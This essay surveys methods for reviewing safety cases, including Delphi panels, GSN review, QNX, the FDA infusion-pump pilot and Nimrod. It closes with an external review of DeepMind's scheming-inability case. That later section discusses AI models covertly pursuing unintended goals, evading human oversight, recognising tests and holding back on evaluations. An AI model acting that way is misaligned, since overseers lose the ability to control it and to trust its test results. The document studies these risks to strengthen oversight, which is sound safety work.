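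In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the method. Delphi panels outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. They outperformed a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured methods. Most of this research concerns numerical estimates and forecasts, so it provides little evidence on whether Delphi helps people think of new objections.

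Each reviewer could privately list doubts about the break-in claim and estimate the probability that it is true. The coordinator would then circulate all the doubts without names, and the reviewers would assess one another's points. Only the first lists would be independent, because reviewers could take later points from the circulated doubts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a Delphi panel made up entirely of AI systems. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned each copy one of 40 expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability and saw a summary of the others' answers before the next round. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to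 copies whose answers changed less.

The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a sample safety case on cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around further training.

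The researchers ran the panel ten times and got similar answers each time, which they consider an advantage over human experts. But a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. Success on Metaculus questions, which later events settled, also may not carry over to doubts about a safety case.

The stopping rule can also hide an unusual estimate. If 49 copies gave a defeater a probability of 5% and one gave it 60%, the standard deviation would be about eight points. The process would stop immediately, with an average of about 6%, and nobody would learn why one copy gave 60%. A human panel with the same rule would have the same problem. The AI panel rated only defeaters that people had already written, so the experiment did not test whether it could find new ones.

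### What groups fail to discuss

A group of reviewers can also overlook a point that one of them already knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for president of the student body. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be the best. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so each person saw only a few of them. Together the members still had all the information, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

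Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can find the right answer only by combining what they know. A safety review can create one by accident. Suppose everyone on a panel knows the model failed all 40 exercises. One reviewer also knows that the scoring software crashed during some of them, another that the testers used outdated tools, and a third that the model had succeeded at a similar task elsewhere. Each fact may seem minor to the person who knows it, but together they could overturn the claim.

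Discussion tends to repeat what everybody already knows, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has a 0.3 chance of mentioning it, a group of four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of hearing a fact they all know, but a 30% chance of hearing one that only one member knows. In a 2012 review of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

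These experiments exaggerate the harm of ignoring what only one person mentions, because the researchers made sure that the scattered facts were both true and decisive. Many points that only one safety reviewer raises will be trivial or mistaken, but a panel cannot tell which until it has heard them.

Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which giving group members recognised expert roles brought out more of the information that only one member had. A safety panel could do this by announcing at the start who has read the test logs and who has run attacks on real networks. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began, which is another reason to choose reviewers who don't all expect the claim to be true.

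The coordinator of a safety review should collect every reviewer's questions in writing before the reviewers talk or see one another's lists. This records which questions more than one reviewer raised independently and keeps questions from getting lost in the discussion.

Points that only one reviewer raised then need separate discussion. The panel could take them first, before time runs short, and ask each reviewer what they knew that prompted the question. For example, a reviewer who asks about the scoring software may have seen crashes in a log that nobody else opened.

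## Challenges and regulators' questions in safety-critical industries

Safety engineers often record a reviewer's challenge in the safety case, along with what the developer did about it. Regulators also question manufacturers before letting them sell a product. These records can show whether a question led to a new test, a changed design or only a clearer sentence, which peer review rarely shows.

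### How reviewers work through an argument

Many engineers draw safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses different shapes for claims, evidence and the reasoning between them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes a review method adapted from work by Tim Kelly:

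1. Identify the claims, evidence and assumptions.
2. Check the structure for faults such as circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role.
3. Check that the author has explained each step and defined the terms.
4. Look for weaknesses in the argument itself.
5. Check that the evidence exists and supports the claims.

In step 4, a reviewer of the break-in case might ask whether the 40 exercises cover enough kinds of attack, whether two supposedly separate tests rely on the same scoring software, or whether the developer tested an earlier version of the model. The working group advises reviewers to name the specific weakness, because an author can act more easily on "lack of coverage" than on "insufficient argument".

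It also advises reviewers to consider stopping when an argument fails a step, since an argument can look weak in step 4 only because the author explained it poorly. Reviewers often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and then spend several rounds commenting on presentation. If five reviewers ask what the developer is claiming, they probably haven't reached the stage where they would find gaps in the argument. The developer should expect different questions after rewriting the document.

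Reviewers also need to challenge the right part of the argument. The working group warns that reviewers can easily attack sound evidence when the real problem is what the author infers from it. Suppose several reviewers of the break-in case say that the 40 results are unreliable, but their actual concern is that the testers used poor tools. The developer could prove that every result is accurate without addressing that concern.

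Similar advice exists for Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), another way of setting out a safety case. Adelard's *CPNI publishes new security-informed safety page containing a range of useful guidance* lists a set of CAE guides published by the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, including one on reviewing and challenging a safety case. Spriggs (2012), in *The Argument is Ready for Review*, began a checklist for reviewers of GSN diagrams and recommended that authors always use it too. If authors answer the standard questions before the review, any question reviewers still repeat is more likely to be about the particular system.

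### Removing reasons for doubt

People who write safety cases usually look for evidence that a claim is true, but in eliminative argumentation they list the reasons it might be false and try to rule out each one. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, traces the idea to the philosopher Francis Bacon and uses it to measure confidence. If reviewers have identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". This is not a probability, so 4|6 does not mean that the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true.

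They illustrate the method with the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
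- The people in the trials may not have been typical users.
- The conditions may not have been typical.

Goodenough and colleagues treat the first four doubts as eliminated, which gives a confidence of 4|6. They give a reason for eliminating only one of them, which is that the review followed accepted practice. A later reviewer who had doubts about the logs would learn that someone had dismissed them, but not why.

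Repeated questions can distort this measure. If two more reviewers ask whether the users were typical and the developer logs each question separately, 4|6 becomes 4|8 even though nobody has found a new problem, so the developer has to merge matching questions before counting. A newly discovered doubt also makes the score look worse, so a developer who cares about the score has a reason not to search for doubts.

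Goodenough and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by focusing on the doubts that remain rather than the total number. In the keypad example, the developer needs evidence from typical users in typical conditions, however many doubts are on the list. They accept that people can always think of more doubts, and they stop when no further doubt seems credible. That judgement depends on who makes it, so a group whose members all share a blind spot can stop too early.

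### Asking for exceptions

In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Chris Hobbs of BlackBerry QNX describes six safety cases that the company prepared between 2010 and 2016 for its operating system, whose uses include cars. Each contained two versions of the argument, one in GSN and one as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram for calculating probabilities. All six satisfied the outside auditors. For its 2018 certification, QNX asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and Hobbs reports that they found more than twenty problems that everybody had missed.

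One problem concerned QNX's rule that programmers publish the results of a program that checks code for errors whenever they submitted a code change for review. During earlier safety cases, somebody always asked whether programmers were following this rule. The programmers said yes, and a check of randomly chosen changes appeared to confirm it.

In 2018 the question changed to whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had not followed the rule. Some then said that they always published the results for the first version of a change, but not always for later versions. They had worried about this for a while but had never thought it serious enough to report.

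Repeating the original question had not exposed the gap. Nobody was trying to mislead the company. The question was about what programmers generally did, so "yes" was a reasonable answer. Asking for exceptions made it easier to mention a small concern. A developer that has answered the same question several times should try asking its staff for a counterexample before treating the matter as settled.

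The other problems Hobbs describes followed the same pattern. QNX sent its customers regular reports of bugs that might affect safety, and managers would have said that the reports went out on schedule. When the engineers deliberately doubted this, they found that some had gone out late. They also doubted whether tests that introduced artificial faults represented the random errors that occur in real use. They could not eliminate that doubt, so QNX began to make the tests more realistic.

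Some of the problems were trivial. Others required changes that QNX could not make immediately, so it sent the certification body thirteen requests for permission to correct problems over time. This is the company's own account and there was no comparison group, so the engineers might have found some of the problems through any fresh look at the system. But the earlier reviews had involved two kinds of argument and outside auditors, so changing the questions probably helped.

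### From doubt to decision

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, has rules for handling doubts. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of an argument, even if they can say only that something seems wrong (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). The method's software applies the strict rule described earlier, so an unresolved doubt leaves the top claim unsupported.

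Someone then investigates, with one of three results:

- **Refuted.** The investigator shows that the doubt is mistaken. It stays on file as a comment.
- **Confirmed.** The doubt is correct, so the developer must change the argument and perhaps the system.
- **Accepted as a residual risk.** The developer leaves the problem in place and explains why it is unlikely or minor enough to tolerate.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A reviewer doubts that these three points are enough. Investigation shows that the evidence is all correct but the claim is incomplete, because it covers only whether the light works now and the customer also needs it to keep working.

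The table applies these rules to the break-in case, with invented answers. It also shows how many reviewers asked each question, which Assurance 2.0 does not require.

| Question | Defeater | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model succeed with better tools? (four reviewers) | The failures may reflect the tools and not the model's ability | The developer repeats the exercises with better tools, and the model breaks in twice | Confirmed: the developer must withdraw the claim or change the system |
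| Did the software score successes as failures? (two reviewers) | The results may be wrong | An outside reviewer rescores all 40 exercises from the original logs and finds no successes | Refuted: the answer stays on file |
| Why are there no attacks on cloud services? (one reviewer) | The exercises may not cover an important kind of attack | Customers cannot yet connect the model to cloud services | Accepted as a residual risk until customers gain that access |
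| Did the model recognise the exercises as tests? (one reviewer) | The model may have held back | The developer has no evidence either way | Open: the claim remains unsupported |

Only one reviewer asked the last question, but it blocks the claim just as the question from four reviewers does. This protects rare doubts from the kind of filtering NeurIPS area chairs applied. The developer should still record who asked each question and whether they had seen the other reviewers' questions.

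Bloomfield and colleagues keep a record of resolved doubts, partly because later reviewers may have similar ones. A new reviewer may therefore repeat a question only because they have not seen the earlier answer. Reviewers may also raise a doubt just to get a fuller explanation, so an argument with a long record of doubts does not necessarily have many gaps.

A short log can also be misleading because the software assumes that each step in an argument is sound unless somebody attaches a doubt to it. Reviewers still have to think of those doubts themselves. If nobody had asked whether the model recognised the exercises as tests, the fourth row would not exist and the log would contain no open questions.

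### The infusion-pump pilot

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids into patients at a controlled rate. After persistent problems with these devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in April 2010 that manufacturers submit a safety case when they apply to sell a new or modified pump. It then studied 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012.

FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports four findings about applications with safety cases:

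- Manufacturers took more days to answer the agency's questions.
- The agency cleared more pumps for sale.
- Manufacturers withdrew fewer applications.
- The agency's own review time did not change significantly.

One would expect these results if the safety cases helped reviewers find real gaps. Manufacturers would need time to run tests or change a design, but could then satisfy the reviewers instead of giving up. If the manufacturers had only left existing evidence out of their applications, they should have been able to reply quickly.

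But manufacturers may also have been slow because safety cases were new to them. Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that the agency considered early attempts not particularly successful. In The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*, Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed the pumps, said preparing safety cases was slowing applications. Manufacturers may have spent some of the extra days rewriting explanations rather than improving pumps.

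The agency does not say how large any of these effects were or describe a comparison group. Any of the other changes it was making could have improved applications. In April 2010 it wrote to manufacturers about design problems, urged them to meet its staff early and offered to have its experts examine their software. From November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered manufacturers. The dates are also unclear, because FDA's *Accomplishments* gives 31 March 2011 as the start of the pilot, so some of the 30 applications probably came before it.

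Clearance alone does not show that a pump is safer. To find out whether the safety cases protected patients, researchers would need to compare later injuries and recalls for similar pumps cleared with and without safety cases.

The FDA and manufacturers also disagreed about how long it takes to prepare a safety assurance case. In *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the FDA estimated about 112 hours. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another had informally surveyed manufacturers and found an average of nearly 13 months of one person's work. The agency kept its estimate, partly because manufacturers were already supposed to do much of this work, including identifying hazards.

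That reply leaves open how manufacturers spent the extra hours. If they were identifying hazards for the first time, the new requirement had exposed a gap in their earlier work, but if they were arranging existing material in a new format, it had mainly added paperwork. A record of what each manufacturer did in response to each question would help to distinguish these cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little evidence on whether safety cases work. The pilot is better evidence than an illustrative example because it involved real products and a real regulator. But it does not show that safety cases caused the improvements, or that repeated questions revealed more gaps than questions asked only once.

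### Questions that follow the rules

A regulator's questions depend on what the law requires it to decide. Manufacturers of the pumps in the pilot had to show that a new pump was as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale, so an FDA reviewer had a clear reason to ask about any difference between the two. If both pumps had the same confusing keypad, the comparison alone would give the reviewer no reason to question it. The safety case partly corrects this because it must address the hazards of the new pump in use as well as its differences from the old one.

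Guidance can also lead a regulator to repeat questions. The agency's final guidance, issued in December 2014, recommends that manufacturers describe many parts of a pump, including the circuits that charge and monitor its battery. If ten manufacturers omit the description of these circuits, reviewers may ask all ten the same question. The repetition would show that the applications lacked a recommended item, but not that the batteries were unsafe.

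The agency had good reason to ask about batteries here. Its study of injury reports and recalls had found that the most commonly reported problems included battery failures, alarm failures, broken components, software error messages and pumps delivering too much or too little fluid. In some reports, the manufacturer had recorded the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these to correctable design problems. A question based on earlier failures deserves more weight than one that reviewers ask only because it is on a form. AI developers could check whether reviewers' repeated questions match the causes of known incidents.

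Records of formal questions also leave out issues the two sides settle earlier. A manufacturer that takes the agency's advice to meet its staff before applying may receive few written questions, even if its first design had serious faults. Another with a better design may receive more because it skipped the meeting. Comparing the two files would then mislead readers about which pump had more gaps.

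Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons. The FDA protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in applications, and it said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results of collecting safety cases.

Comparing regulators would also be difficult because their questions depend partly on the law they apply. If one country's law required a comparison with an existing pump and another's required evidence that the new pump is safe in its own right, two equally competent regulators would ask different questions about the same application. If both still asked about battery failure, their agreement would be stronger evidence of a gap in the safety argument, as it is when reviewers with different expertise agree.

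### How criticisms become guidance

Experienced reviewers sometimes turn the criticisms they keep making into advice for authors. For *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), members of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group chose topics on which they had seen poor practice and found little existing advice. They list several common criticisms of safety cases: untrustworthy evidence, fallacious reasoning, too little support for the conclusion, and a tendency to look only for evidence that the system is safe.

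Authors, reviewers and assessors from industry and universities agreed on the guidance by consensus. They did not publish how often each weakness occurred, so the list reflects their experience and may overrepresent memorable failures. It has some outside support, since Greenwell and colleagues had found fallacies and irrelevant evidence in real safety cases fifteen years earlier.

In the GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks authors to define words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "timely" whenever they use them in a claim. The group also warns against what it calls leaps of faith. In its example, an author claims that an industrial press is acceptably safe because a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts, but readers cannot tell how the cage justifies such a broad claim.

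To fix this, the author adds the missing steps, explaining that the argument will deal with each known hazard in turn, that one hazard is an operator's hands getting trapped in the machinery, and that the cage prevents this. However many readers ask why the cage makes the press safe, the author can answer them without running a test. But writing out the steps also lets a reviewer see that the cage deals with only one hazard, and ask about the others.

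UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case should cover and warns against bad arguments. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led its drafting, has described several of these arguments. In one, a company cites a system's low number of recorded failures in use, although many failures went unreported. Reviewers could check the figures repeatedly without finding an arithmetic error, but with a prompt about unreported failures, they would know to look for the missing evidence.

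A shared warning about unreported failures will prompt several reviewers to ask about them, as a box on a review form would. Authors will also learn to include an answer. Such guidance may improve safety cases but make repeated questions a less useful sign of where gaps remain.

### Nimrod and the hazards left open

The Nimrod safety case shows that recording unresolved problems is not enough. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and was lost with all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. A contractor and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with another company as independent adviser.

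Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the Nimrod found that the contractor working on the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its part of the work. The independent adviser had approved that work without checking it properly. Many involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

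Anyone who counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished. Under Assurance 2.0's rules, each open hazard would have left the overall safety claim unsupported until someone resolved it or justified accepting it. But such rules help only if someone has the authority and the will to stop the project. Hobbs cites the Nimrod as an example of the danger of setting out to prove that a system is safe. That danger is one reason QNX asked its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe.

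The Nimrod inquiry shows that a fatal gap can remain in a safety case even when many questions are unresolved. Asking about the same open hazards again would have added little information; someone needed to insist on answers. Because the inquiry followed a disaster, it cannot show how many other safety cases pass review with gaps of this size.

Other failures arise because nobody properly identifies the danger. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how aircraft engineering separates verification, which checks that engineers have built what the safety requirements describe, from requirements validation, which checks that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They write that failures of validation have played a part in every modern aircraft accident, and that none resulted from a failure of verification.

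Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, and the developers had not properly dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing. Testing whether MCAS responded correctly to the sensor's readings would not have revealed the problem, because the readings could be wrong.

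Bloomfield and Rushby do not list the accidents behind their general claim, so it rests largely on their knowledge of the industry. They also found that much of the 2024 discussion of AI assurance was about general good practice, with too little attention to hazards in particular uses. These hazards are hard for the developer of a general-purpose model to identify because it may not know how customers will use the model. The companies that build products on the model therefore have to identify some of the hazards.

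So far, most questions about the break-in case have concerned verification, such as whether the software scored the results correctly. A reviewer concerned with validation would ask whether breaking into a network from outside is the right danger to test. A customer may give the model a password and legitimate access, and the model could then steal or destroy data without breaking in.

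## Six reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Few outsiders have published a full review of an AI developer's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how six people applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers questioned both the company's tests and its account of how a model could cause harm. They also compared their first impressions with their final findings, which reviewers rarely do in public.

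### The argument

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while in use inside the company. This is an inability argument, which is meant to hold even if the model has bad goals. A control argument would instead rely on the safeguards around the model.

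DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means the ability to get around human oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the model's own deployment. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise can be at least 80% sure that both are true. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion must therefore either dispute a premise or show that the conclusion claims more than the premises support.

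DeepMind supported the stealth part of the first premise by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus among experts. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later named the three threats behind this reasoning: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

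Tests supported the second premise. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges. On eight of those eleven, it failed all 50 attempts.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, which together comes to roughly four months of one person's work. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

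The reviewers began by studying the review method. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts and an opinion on whether the case was complete. Over the next six weeks they divided up the detailed work, which included checking the logic, listing ways the model could cause harm, weighing the test results and writing counter-cases. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, as QNX's engineers had done with their own operating system.

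The reviewers had much less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to supply their own definitions and description of the system. Most of their questions therefore never got an answer that could show whether the reviewers had found a gap or only missing information.

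The reviewers' experience with the main claim shows why replies matter. DeepMind's diagram stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. The reviewers came to understand that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That explains the wording but makes the case depend heavily on oversight that DeepMind had described only in general terms.

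With closer contact, the reviewers might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing anything else.

### What the first readings found

When the reviewers pooled their first impressions, they found many of the problems they later analysed in detail. They could already see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance noticed more at this stage.

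A developer could reasonably conclude that a few experienced readers can quickly find many of the problems in a safety case, although the reviewers made this comparison themselves, after they knew the results, and did not publish the first lists. They had also all studied the same two methods the week before. Nobody copied anyone else's doubts, but studying the same methods may have led several reviewers to look for the same faults, such as undefined terms and unexplained steps.

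The review also does not report how many people raised each doubt. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how much the six lists overlapped, use capture-recapture to estimate how many doubts all six people missed, or tell whether doubts raised by several people held up better under analysis than doubts raised by only one. Even the finding about experience is hard to interpret, because if one expert wrote most of the pooled list, the list shows the value of that expert rather than agreement among six people.

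The more systematic part of the review cannot fill this gap because it did not produce two independent readings of the same branch. Two members searched the argument for defeaters, but each took a separate branch and then criticised the other's work. This covered the whole argument efficiently.

Publishing the six original lists, without names but with each author's experience, would answer most of these questions at little cost.

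### Doubts that nobody developed

At the end of the project the reviewers went back to their first impressions and found four significant doubts that they had not developed:

- The case considers whether the model is able to scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
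- DeepMind calls the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

We don't know whether each of these doubts came from one reviewer or several. The reviewers say only that they might have developed the doubts with more time.

The last doubt proved important in a follow-up project, in which Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. A team of four spent twelve weeks on the exercise and considered using DeepMind's case as part of the company's own safety case. They concluded that DeepMind's case was in effect a control case, because it assumed oversight that existed inside DeepMind, which customers do not get when they buy the model.

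The follow-up team also listed many of the same defeaters as the first team, such as the possibility that a model acts faster than its overseers can respond. This repetition adds little evidence, because Barrett and Bloomfield took part in both projects and the follow-up team had access to the first review. But the follow-up team also considered the case from a customer's perspective, which was new and showed the importance of a doubt that the first team had raised but not developed.

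DeepMind has a good answer to the doubt about inclination. A model's inclinations do not matter until it is able to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, and it allows the company to accept the risk from a model at that level if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

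In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader noted that Gemini 3.1 had shown more scheming-related reasoning than earlier versions. The reader asked whether the newer model was better at recognising opportunities, less well aligned or more willing to play along with a fictional scenario.

### Missing information

Many of the reviewers' questions were about what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In a separate 2025 paper, its researchers described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, the reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

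The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. They did not know which tools the model would have, who would check its work, or whether the case covered harm that a person and a scheming model caused together.

The developer could probably answer these questions from existing records. But a definition can also change whether the argument works. The robotics company in the follow-up project set its limit at a $10 million loss, a hundredth of the reviewers' figure. An argument that rules out billion-dollar disasters may not help a customer who needs to rule out much smaller ones.

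### Counter-examples to the first premise

The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth, and described two in detail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes.

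Both incidents count against one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But only CrowdStrike is a counter-example under the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, CrowdStrike may not be a counter-example either.

DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate, covert action. That would be a fair defence of a claim limited to scheming, but not of the broad claim in its diagram. The accidents are relevant even to the narrower claim. If ordinary checks can miss an accident of that size, DeepMind needs evidence that its own checks would catch deliberate, covert action on the same scale.

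The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a third example, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised positions. This example deserved more attention than the two accidents because it involves deliberate concealment, which makes it closer to DeepMind's argument. DeepMind could reply that the trader was unusually skilled at concealment, but it would then need to say how much skill "top human-level" means.

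DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for its claim about oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. DeepMind could publish a fuller analysis if it has one, and otherwise it needs a new argument.

The evidence for the other half of the premise was also weaker than DeepMind suggested. DeepMind cited two works to show that experts agree a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed out that one of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning to satisfy the measure of success instead of doing the task.

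The reviewers also objected to the way DeepMind combined its premises. If situational awareness alone is enough to cause severe harm in some situations, showing that a model lacks stealth would not rule out harm in those situations. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities. DeepMind had tested for both, so it could attempt this stronger argument, but both sets of tests would then need to be convincing.

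### What the tests show about deployment

The reviewers judged each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Bayes' rule uses. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and many of the tests were too similar to treat as separate evidence.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. A model might fail a test of situational awareness because it stopped too soon or used its tools badly. It might also do better in real use, where it could have more information, a memory of earlier sessions or additional tools.

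The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on whether the model realised that it needed to change a settings file to complete its task. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

If a model fails 50 independent attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More failed attempts would reduce that figure for the same challenge, but would not show how the model behaves on a different one.

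The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for attaching test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. Feakins and colleagues made the same criticism of another published framework. Both groups use safety engineering methods, so their training may explain why they both looked for this fault. But anyone can check whether the explanation is there, so their shared training is less of a concern than it would be if the criticism were a matter of taste.

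DeepMind could answer some of the reviewers' questions by disclosing existing information, but others would require new work.

| Question | Could disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the case support a decision to use or release the model? | Yes, probably in a sentence |
| How much harm counts as severe? | Yes, but the answer may expose the argument to counter-examples |
| Who uses the model, with what tools and oversight? | Yes, but the description may reveal weak oversight |
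| Does severe harm always require exceptional stealth? | No, unless DeepMind has an unpublished analysis that shows it |
| Would the model still fail with the tools and memory it has in real use? | Only if DeepMind has already run those tests |
| Did the model hold back during the tests? | Only if DeepMind has already checked |

### The doubts DeepMind had already raised

The reviewers' published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which they marked as already noted by DeepMind. Those ten include concerns that companies may oversee AI less strictly to save money, that the tests are too specific, and that the human scores used for comparison came from very few people.

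The reviewers had read DeepMind's list before writing theirs, so the repetition shows mainly that they considered the doubts unresolved, not that two groups had found the same gaps independently. DeepMind said its case would hold for the near future despite these doubts. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

The other ten defeaters are better evidence of what outside review added. They include the objections that the main claim is too broad and that testing a model by itself provides little information about a system with tools and memory.

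DeepMind deserves credit for publishing doubts about its own argument. A developer that had published none might have received fewer repeated criticisms, and its case would have looked stronger to anyone who judged it by counting them.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, none of which tried to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers first argued that the tests could not show that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. This argument combined six objections, including that the tests were similar and that there was no check that the model was trying its best. The reviewers thought any one of these objections, if strong enough, would undermine the claim. They also argued that testing alone could not provide the very high confidence that other industries demand for the most dangerous failures. Those industries often require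 a failure probability of around one in a billion, which would take about three billion independent trials without a failure to establish by testing.

The second counter-case was that DeepMind had relied too much on human oversight. People who review a model's work can become tired, trust it too readily or have too much to check. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake, which would be less likely among employees. The counter-case expanded on several doubts that DeepMind had listed itself.

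The third concerned how DeepMind operates as a company, which other safety-critical industries assess as well as testing the product. The reviewers wanted evidence that DeepMind controlled changes to its models, protected its testing software, gave someone the authority to stop a deployment and employed competent safety staff. Their list of 20 defeaters mentioned commercial pressure but not change control or staff competence. Going through the argument claim by claim had given them little reason to ask about subjects that DeepMind had left out.

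But the third counter-case would apply to almost any safety case that consisted only of test results, so it reveals less about DeepMind specifically. Some of the missing information was also available in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which describes an internal council that makes release decisions and evaluators who work outside the model's development team. DeepMind could have answered part of the criticism by including these arrangements in its argument, although the description doesn't show that they are adequate.

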